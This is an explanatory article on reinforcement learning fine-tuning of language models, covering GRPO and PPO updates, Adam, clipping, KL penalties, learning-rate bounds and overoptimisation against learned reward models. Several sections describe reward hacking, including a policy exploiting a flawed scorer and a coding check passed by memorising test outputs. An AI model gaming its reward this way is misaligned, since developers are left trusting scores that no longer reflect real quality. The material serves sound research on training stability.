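# Stability of reinforcement learning fine-tuning: reward hacking, forgetting, and what learning-rate schedules and KL penalties do about them

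## How reinforcement learning fine-tuning works, one update at a time

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training large language models. It starts with a model that has already learnt to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to follow instructions. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. ChatGPT made the method widely known in a form that bases the scores on human preferences. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with the first successful use of a newer form, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct.

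A run consists of hundreds or thousands of small updates. Most of the time the scores go up and the model gets better at the task. But sometimes the model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring, loses abilities it had before, or breaks down midway through a run that had been going well. The usual remedies are learning-rate schedules and penalties for drifting away from the starting model, which act on different parts of the update.

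### One pass through the loop

The model in training is the *policy*: for any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. A response is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to each token in turn. One update then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample several responses to each from the current policy.
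2. Score every response. The score is the reward.
3. Turn each reward into an *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse the response did than the policy's usual attempt at that prompt.
4. Compute the change in weights that makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and take one small optimiser step in that direction.
5. Go back to the start with the changed model.

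*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm now common in reinforcement learning fine-tuning. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. They sampled 64 responses per question, used a batch size of 1,024, and made a single update after each round of sampling.

Because the policy generates its own training data, each update changes the data for the next one. Training is *on-policy* when the responses come from the current policy and *off-policy* when they come from an older or different model. *DeepSeekMath* compares the two on a smaller model, training one variant on correct responses sampled once from the starting model and the other on correct responses sampled afresh from the changing policy. The variants performed about equally well early on, while the policy still resembled the starting model, but the one trained on fresh samples performed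 clearly better later.

### From rewards to a direction

Step 4 rests on a short piece of calculus. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. The quantity to maximise is the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is itself an average over the policy's own samples:

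$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

In the policy gradient, the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that makes a response more probable, and the reward scales the step in that direction. Nothing else about the response affects the update, so an answer that earned its reward by a trick is reinforced as strongly as one that earned the same reward by sound reasoning.

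With rewards of 0 and 1 the raw formula pushes up every correct response and does nothing about wrong ones, and the estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline helps. Any constant that does not depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = 0$. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains an extra model to predict a baseline for each token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, drops that model and compares each response with the others to the same prompt:

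$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards for that prompt.

If 2 of 8 responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 in the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, including the tokens of a false start that the model later corrected.

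Some side effects of this formula reappear in the failures described in later sections. If only 1 of the 8 answers had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rare successes get a large push. Lambert notes that this over-weights prompts where nearly all answers agree, and that some researchers therefore drop the division by the standard deviation. The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker push per token than a short wrong one.

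If all 8 responses are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens on prompts that are too easy or too hard, and also when the policy's responses become less varied during training. The standard remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes token choices more random. A drawback, according to *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026), is that the added noise is independent from one token to the next.

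### How big a step

The simplest optimiser would multiply the gradient by a *learning rate* $\alpha$ and add the result to the weights. Nearly everyone uses Adam instead, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, and Adam changes what the learning rate means. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves the weight by

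$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon_{\text{Adam}}},$$

where the hats mark a correction for both averages having started at zero, and $\epsilon_{\text{Adam}}$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiply every gradient by ten and both top and bottom grow tenfold, so the step stays the same. The learning rate is therefore roughly the distance that a weight travels in one update when successive gradients agree. In the *DeepSeekMath* run that distance was about one millionth.

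When successive gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel in $m$ and the step shrinks. But with the common setting in which $m$ keeps 90% of its old value at each update, pure-noise gradients still typically produce steps of about 0.23 times the learning rate. A policy with nothing left to learn from its prompts will therefore keep moving randomly as long as the learning rate stays high. Because of the rescaling, steps can also stay large when the signal is weak. If most groups in a batch have zero advantage, the few others determine the direction, and Adam moves the weights about as far as before once its averages have caught up.

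*Batch size*, the number of responses used to compute each update, controls how noisy the direction is. Quadrupling it halves the noise in the gradient without changing the average direction.

A learning-rate schedule sets $\alpha$ over the run. A constant schedule keeps one value throughout. *Warmup* raises the rate from near zero over the first updates. One reason to use it with Adam is that on the first update $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is almost exactly +1 or −1 for every weight with a non-zero gradient, so each of those weights moves by the full learning rate based on a single batch. *Decay* lowers the rate later in the run, commonly linearly or along a cosine curve, which reduces the jitter. Warmup and decay change the size of the steps, but the reward function still determines which responses the steps favour.

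No formula gives the right learning rate. Lambert recommends trying ten over a wide range for every new base model, then searching again within the best part of that range.

### What clipping limits

Sampling is slow and expensive, so many implementations take several optimiser steps on one batch of responses before sampling again. After the first of these steps the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this through the probability ratio

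$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is a token, $s_t$ is everything before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. The PPO objective for each token is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \rho_t^{\text{clip}} A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t^{\text{clip}}$ is the ratio clipped to stay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, typically with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. GRPO uses the same expression.

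Suppose the sampling policy gave a token probability 0.30 and the response turned out well. The optimiser raises the probability until it reaches 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. Above that, the objective is flat and this token contributes no further gradient. For a response that turned out badly, the objective is flat below 0.24. If the probability has moved the wrong way, say down to 0.20 after a good response, the minimum in the formula preserves the gradient so that the optimiser can correct the error.

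*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as removing the incentive to push the ratio outside the interval. This is not a hard limit, because tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can move a token's probability further. Clipping still works well. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. The tasks were small and did not involve language, so the results show the danger of reusing a batch without any restraint but are weak evidence about the best $\varepsilon$ for a language model.

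The ratio compares the policy with the one that sampled the *current batch*, and the algorithm replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with the latest policy before every new round of sampling, so clipping does not limit how far the policy can move over the whole run. A token whose probability rose from 0.30 to 0.36 in one round can rise by another fifth in the next. When the implementation takes only one optimiser step per batch, as in the *DeepSeekMath* run, the ratio equals 1 at that step and clipping has no effect. Lambert describes this as common, though not universal, for language models. The recipe in *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training reasoning models, takes 16 steps per batch. The developers of the open Tülu 3 models took 4 at the smaller sizes but only 1 at 405 billion parameters, to keep training stable.

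A separate term is needed to keep the policy close to the starting model. The GRPO objective, as *DAPO* writes it out, contains both the clipped ratio to $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen *reference policy*, usually the starting model. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models switch this penalty off, so their objective no longer refers to the starting model.

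### Measuring distance with KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order of the two. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

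Imagine a prompt with two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5; after training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

- KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats
- KL(reference ‖ policy) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

If the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and the policy moves to 0.99 and 0.01, KL(policy ‖ reference) rises to 0.64 and KL(reference ‖ policy) rises to 1.61. If the probability of B falls to zero, KL(policy ‖ reference) reaches only log 2 ≈ 0.69, while KL(reference ‖ policy) becomes infinite. KL(policy ‖ reference) therefore penalizes the policy only mildly for abandoning things the reference policy used to do. It becomes large when the policy often does something the reference policy almost never did.

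Most fine-tuning code tracks and penalises the version KL(policy ‖ reference), partly because it is easy to estimate by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Values from different runs may not be directly comparable, because some software reports the figure per token and some per response. A value of 0.001 nats per token comes to 1 nat over a response of 1,000 tokens. The term "KL penalty" can also refer to the one Schulman and colleagues tested, which measures the distance from the sampling policy instead of the reference.

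The two directions of KL also distinguish reinforcement learning from *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the method it is usually compared with in studies of forgetting. SFT trains the model to reproduce a fixed set of responses written by people or other models. *DeepSeekMath* describes both methods with one formula, in which each token contributes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ times a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1 and the text comes from a dataset, whereas in GRPO the coefficient depends on the advantage and the text comes from the policy. Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising KL(data ‖ policy), because the two differ only by the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty corresponds to minimising KL in the opposite order, KL(policy ‖ target), where the target is the distribution that would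 maximise the penalised reward. SFT therefore raises the probability of text the model might never have written, while reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of text it already writes.

### Where the reward comes from

To score qualities such as clarity or helpfulness, developers train a *reward model*. This is usually another language model, trained on pairs of responses in which people marked the better one. It outputs a single number for any response, but its scores are guesses for kinds of response that those people never saw.

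A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that checks the model's output. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For programming tasks, it runs the model's code against unit tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, though some setups give partial credit. The choice of reward is independent of the algorithm. For example, the *DeepSeekMath* run used a learned reward model even though its questions had checkable answers.

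Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable with learned reward models but describes models as robust to it in domains with verifiable rewards. The second claim seems too generous. His example of a coding reward tests a Fibonacci function on three inputs, so a function that only stored those three outputs would earn the full reward. Both kinds of reward are proxies for the intended behaviour, and they differ in how far they depart from it and how easily a policy can exploit the difference.

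### Three ways a run goes wrong

*Reward hacking* occurs when a model raises its proxy reward through behaviour that does not improve, or that harms, what the reward was meant to measure. During training, the reward keeps rising while an independent measure, such as human ratings or a hidden set of tests, levels off or falls.

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on something new. The training reward still looks healthy, and the damage shows only on benchmarks unrelated to the task. Lambert treats a drop of 10 to 20 points on normally stable tests, such as the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, as a sign that something in the setup is badly broken.

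In a *collapse*, a run that had been improving suddenly loses reward and test accuracy and does not recover. The collapse is visible in the reward curve itself, and it often comes with an abrupt change in gradient size or in the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its choices are.

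## How many small updates add up

At a learning rate of one millionth, a single update barely changes a model. The total change over a run depends mainly on whether successive updates push in the same direction.

### Directed and random drift

Suppose training has moved the weights from $\theta_0$ by a total of $\delta$. As long as $\delta$ is small, the KL divergence from the starting policy is approximately quadratic in it:

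$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0+\delta} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}}\big[\nabla\log\pi\,\nabla\log\pi^\top\big].$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly moving the weights in each direction changes the policy's probabilities. The formula has no linear term because KL has its minimum, zero, where the two policies are the same. In this approximation, KL(policy ‖ reference) and KL(reference ‖ policy) are equal.

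Now write $\delta$ as the sum of $n$ steps, $d_1 + \dots + d_n$, and expand:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i d_i^\top F d_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} d_i^\top F d_j.$$

The first sum has $n$ terms, each equal to the KL $k$ that one step would cause on its own. The second has $n(n-1)$ terms, one for every ordered pair of different steps. If all the steps are identical, each of those terms also equals $k$ and the total is $n^2k$. If the steps point in independent random directions, the pair terms average to zero and the total is $nk$.

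If $k = 0.00001$ nats, the formula gives 10 nats after 1,000 identical steps and 0.01 nats after 1,000 random ones. A change of 0.01 nats would turn a 50–50 choice between two answers into roughly 57–43. Ten nats is about the KL divergence between sampling one response and always picking the highest-scoring of 60,000, according to a formula used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The quadratic approximation is unreliable that far out, so the figure shows only that the policy has moved very far from its starting point.

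Real updates have both a random part and a directed part. If the pair terms average 1% of $k$, the total after 1,000 steps is $k(1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 999{,}000)$, or about 0.11 nats, of which the directed part contributes 0.10. The directed part exceeds the random part after about 100 steps, even though any two updates would look almost unrelated.

The same arithmetic explains why clipping, or any other limit on single steps, does not bound the whole run. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), a study of how reinforcement learning alters weights, proposes that the weights change so little partly because on-policy training keeps every update on a short KL "leash", which limits how far each step moves the policy. Even if that is right, 1,000 steps of 0.00001 nats each could end 0.01 or 10 nats from the start while staying within the same per-step limit.

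### Evidence for a steady direction

Gao and colleagues trained language models from the GPT-3 series with PPO against a learned reward model, mostly without a KL penalty. They found that KL(policy ‖ starting policy) grew approximately quadratically with the number of steps, as it would if the updates kept moving the policy in the same direction. They therefore treat $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as a distance that adds up over training, and use it as the horizontal axis when plotting reward against drift. With strong KL penalties, the divergence levelled off. Gao and colleagues also note that PPO's limit on each round of updates makes the KL grow much more slowly. The quadratic pattern comes from plots of one experimental setup, and steps that grew larger over time could produce a similar curve.

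Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They took saved checkpoints from reinforcement learning runs with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. They measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for. Over 70% of weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7, and the values clustered near 0.8, compared with around 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. The pattern held across 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The log-probabilities that the models gave to words such as "wait" and "but" in a fixed set of texts also rose steadily.

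A straight line fitted to a pure random walk, which has no trend, has an average $R^2$ of about 0.44, because the walk tends to end away from where it started. An $R^2$ of 0.7 is therefore weaker evidence of a trend than it sounds, though the values near 0.8 for most weights are still well above 0.44. Extrapolation gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues drew a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 and extended it without further training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, kept improving until the projected weights for about step 900, and then fell. If the first 300 steps had mostly been noise, tripling the displacement would hardly have helped.

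The change is more regular in a summary of the weights than in individual weights. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) takes the largest component of the change in each weight matrix and finds that its size grows almost perfectly linearly, with $R^2$ above 0.98 in most matrices. Other work, which the paper cites, fits a nonlinear predictor to the path instead of assuming it is straight.

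Individual updates don't show this straight path. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared each new gradient with Adam's running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.007 in reinforcement learning and 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. The path in reinforcement learning can still be straight over hundreds of steps, because a shared component too weak to notice in one gradient can dominate the sum. The figure for supervised fine-tuning suggests that its weights have a low $R^2$ because they follow a curve rather than wander at random.

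Wang and colleagues argue that noisy updates add up to such a straight path because of the noise itself. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, so, they argue, rare and subtle patterns get lost and only frequent ones accumulate. When they added artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning, the median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again. They also prove that the GRPO gradient stays close to the average gradient of the starting model's successful responses, but the proof assumes that the model remains in a range where its behaviour is nearly linear in the weights, which is a large part of what needs explaining.

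Their tests of other explanations are more informative about learning rates. Replacing Adam with plain gradient steps left the paths straight. Raising the learning rate tenfold, to $10^{-5}$, also left them straight, but it made training less stable and lowered AIME 2024 accuracy by roughly 30%.

### When a step can be expected to help

Even when updates have a steady average direction, individual steps may not improve the model. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result from optimisation theory to show how the benefit of a step depends on its size and on the noise in the gradient.

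Let $J$ be the average reward, and assume it is *$L$-smooth*: moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most $L$ times that distance. Then for any move $\Delta$,

$$J(\theta+\Delta) \ge J(\theta) + \nabla J\cdot\Delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The middle term is the gain that the gradient predicts, and the last is the most that curvature can take away from it. In plain gradient ascent, $\Delta = \eta\hat g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\hat g$ the gradient estimated from one batch. Split the estimate into the true gradient, a systematic error $b$, and random noise $\xi$ with mean zero and average squared length Var:

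$$\hat g = \nabla J + b + \xi.$$

The noise drops out of the average of $\nabla J\cdot\hat g$, which is $\|\nabla J\|^2 + \nabla J\cdot b$. It remains in the average of $\|\hat g\|^2$, which is $\|\nabla J\|^2 + 2\nabla J\cdot b + \|b\|^2 + \text{Var}$. Substituting both and collecting terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta+\eta\hat g)] - J(\theta) \ \ge\ \underbrace{\eta\Big(1-\tfrac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla J\|^2}_{\text{true progress}} + \underbrace{\eta(1-L\eta)\,\nabla J\cdot b}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{\tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(\text{Var}+\|b\|^2\big)}_{\text{noise penalty}}.$$

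Halving a small learning rate $\eta$ roughly halves the progress and the bias but cuts the noise penalty to a quarter. This is the argument for lowering the learning rate when noise dominates, and Zhang and colleagues based a scheduler on it.

With no bias, and writing $g$ for the true gradient, the right-hand side is positive only if

$$\eta < \frac{2\|g\|^2}{L\,(\|g\|^2+\text{Var})}.$$

Here is how the limit changes over an imaginary run with $L = 10$, in which the true gradient shrinks as the model learns:

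| Stage | $\Vert g\Vert^2$ | Var | Limit on $\eta$ | Guaranteed change at $\eta = 0.01$ | Guaranteed change at $\eta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 9 | 0.02 | +0.005 | +0.00095 |
| Late | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.002 | −0.004 | +0.00005 |

A constant learning rate of 0.01 is safe early in this run but not later. A rate of 0.001 would make the late steps safe, but the early steps would make less than a fifth as much progress. The negative entry means that improvement is no longer guaranteed and the average reward could fall by as much as 0.004 in one step, though it may not fall at all, because the bound assumes the worst-case curvature.

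The size of the gradient estimate doesn't distinguish the two stages, because its average squared length, $\|g\|^2 + \text{Var}$, is 10 in both. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and saw the gradient norm rise late in training. They expected the true gradient to be shrinking by then, so they concluded that noise dominated the estimate. That is plausible, but the norm alone cannot establish it. Comparing gradients from separate batches at the same weights would separate signal from noise.

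Larger batches also raise the limit. With four times as many independent responses per update, the late variance falls from 9.9 to about 2.5 and the limit rises from 0.002 to nearly 0.008.

Bias is harder to deal with because a lower learning rate slows the drift it causes and the useful progress by about the same factor. If the bias is twice as large as the true gradient and points the opposite way, even infinitesimally small steps lower the average reward. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues study, bias arises because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same text.

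### The noise floor at a constant rate

Setting the bound to zero, again without bias, and solving for the gradient gives

$$\|g\|^2 = \frac{L\eta\,\text{Var}}{2-L\eta}.$$

On a simple dome-shaped reward surface with curvature $L$ in every direction and constant noise, this is exactly the average squared gradient at which a run stops improving. The run then hovers near the top because noise cancels, on average, the gains from following the gradient. Its average shortfall from the top is $\eta\,\text{Var}/(2(2-L\eta))$. With $L = 10$ and Var = 10, the shortfall is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.0025 at 0.001. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the shortfall almost in proportion, but running longer at the same rate doesn't remove it.

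The noise in reinforcement learning can change during training. When a policy solves nearly every training prompt, most groups of responses have zero advantage, so the noise in a plain gradient shrinks and the floor falls without any change to the learning rate. But a floor exists only in directions where the reward pulls the policy back after a random step. Where the reward is flat, for instance along directions that affect only tasks outside the training set, the random drift keeps growing with the number of steps.

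### What the bound leaves out

Most importantly, $J$ is the proxy reward, so a step that makes the policy better at exploiting a faulty checker counts as progress in the formula. If the proxy diverges from the intended quality, a well-chosen learning rate only makes the policy improve more reliably on the wrong objective.

The bound also describes plain gradient ascent, while most runs use Adam. In plain gradient ascent, updates shrink along with the gradients as a task nears completion. Adam's rescaling removes this slowdown. It also means that limits such as 0.02 and 0.002 can't be applied directly to an Adam learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The qualitative lesson probably carries over, since Adam also wanders when the noise outweighs the signal, but the threshold does not. In practice, nobody knows $L$, which may change as the policy changes.

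### How much of the model changes

Even if updates accumulate along a steady direction, they can leave most of the weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after training. They found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or training on preference pairs, compared with only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. The changes were spread over almost all layers. In one run they followed in detail, about 20% of the weights moved consistently, and another 8% received updates that cancelled out.

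The KL penalty made almost no difference to how many weights stayed the same (69.8% with it, 68.8% without). Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the large share of unchanged weights mainly to training on text the model would be likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

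Number formats account for much of this, though. Models commonly store weights in *bf16*, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight must move about 0.00006 to round to a different value. An Adam step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is far too small to do that. Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in the more precise *fp32* format, where the small steps accumulate. About 60 steps in the same direction are enough to change the rounded value, but independent random steps of that size would need around 3,700, because their typical sum grows only with the square root of their number.

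*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) measured the effect on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At a learning rate of about $10^{-6}$, each optimiser step changed only 0.4–0.5% of the rounded weights used to generate responses. The policy generating the responses therefore lagged the optimiser by 50 to 150 steps, so even nominally on-policy training was slightly off-policy.

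According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), how many weights change depends mainly on the learning rate. The paper also cites a finding that the sparsity disappears when training is done entirely in fp32. Both findings weaken the idea that reinforcement learning inherently leaves most weights unchanged. They also complicate the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not always know the exact settings used to train the released models. *The Path Not Taken* repeated the comparison with a measure that accounts for bf16 spacing and still found a wide gap, with 36–92% of weights unchanged in reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% in supervised fine-tuning.

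The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. In their later comparison of optimisers, Mukherjee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Adam and with plain gradient steps, using a much larger learning rate for the plain steps. Adam changed about 9% of the weights and plain gradient steps about 0.01%, yet the average scores on six reasoning benchmarks were 55.6 and 55.8 respectively. Adam enlarges the updates to weights with small gradients, so many more of them exceed the rounding threshold, but with no visible benefit here.

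The geometry of the changes fits a mixture of steady and random drift. The 2025 study found that the change to a typical weight matrix has nearly full rank, meaning it spans almost every independent direction. Yet *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* can project a run forward from a single direction per matrix. Perhaps Adam scatters small, mostly useless changes everywhere while the useful drift occupies a few directions. *The Path Not Taken* adds that training hardly changes the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions, and rotates those directions only slightly.

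KL from the reference policy shows more directly whether a policy has moved. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports it for looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. In a successful run on grade-school mathematics, KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084. In four other runs, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, KL was still around 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps, and the models had learnt essentially nothing. A run by Zhang and colleagues on Qwen3-4B-Base used the same learning rate and collapsed after about 300 steps.

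## Reward hacking against a learned reward model

Hundreds of updates in the same direction move the policy far from where it began. The policy is better there only if the reward still matches what people want. With a learned reward model, the match tends to break down as the policy moves further away, and researchers call training past that point *overoptimisation*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

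### A large model in place of human judges

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of a policy's responses at many points in training, and collecting that many human judgements would be expensive. Gao and colleagues instead defined true quality as the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

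Besides PPO, they used *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged and selects whichever of n responses has the highest proxy score. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts are erratic, and a clean pattern appears only when they are averaged over many prompts.

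### A hump-shaped curve

For reinforcement learning, the average gold score followed a simple formula. Let $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{start})}$, and measure the gold score relative to the starting policy. Then

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the coefficient of a KL penalty.) The slope is $R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which is zero at

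$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

The peak gain is $\beta d^*$. The gain is back to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, which is at $e$ times the peak distance, or $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the peak KL. Here are the numbers for an invented case with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$:

| | $d$ | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the peak distance | 2.24 | 5 | 1.52 |
| Peak | 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
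| Twice the peak distance | 8.96 | 80 | 1.10 |
| Back to zero | 12.18 | 148 | 0 |

All such curves have the same shape when distance is measured in units of the peak distance $d^*$. Stopping at $d^*/2$ achieves 85% of the best possible gain, while continuing to $2d^*$ leaves only 61%, so stopping somewhat early loses less of that gain than stopping somewhat late.

In runs without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run whose quality peaked at step 200 would be back at its starting level by about step 540. This suggests that a lower learning rate would delay the peak without raising it, but Gao and colleagues used the same PPO settings throughout, so they did not test this.

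The hump-shaped curve is better established than the exact formula for it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying several, and it can't hold near $d = 0$, where it implies an infinite slope. Their formula for best-of-n, $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, passed a stricter test, since they chose it using data up to 6 nats and it then predicted the results up to 10 nats.

The same rise and fall in quality also appears without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on a summarisation task in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. Quality rose and then fell as KL from the reference policy increased, and in runs with loose KL constraints it peaked after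 a quarter of the training data. The formula above fitted the results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy, the peak comes later and is higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the best gain from 1.79 to 3.09.

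More preference data also helps, provided it is new. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once did not raise the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

Policy size made little difference to overoptimisation, though only two sizes were compared. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest models overoptimised almost at once, which seems to contradict this result. But in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a smaller policy is also a smaller proxy, and their finding may be another case of the proxy-size effect.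 A KL penalty moved the policy along the same curve of gold score against KL and acted like early stopping.

### Two ways for a proxy to mislead

Optimisation selects for errors as well as for quality. Suppose the proxy score of a response is $X + Z$, where $X$ is its true quality and $Z$ is an independent error. Responses with very high totals tend to have both high quality and a lucky error. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of a response with proxy score $c$ is

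$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = c\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

When quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, responses that score 2 on the proxy have an average quality of 1. Pushing the proxy score higher still improves quality, but only half as fast as the score rises. Selecting for noise in this way can therefore explain a growing gap between proxy score and quality, but not a fall in quality, at least when the errors aren't heavy-tailed.

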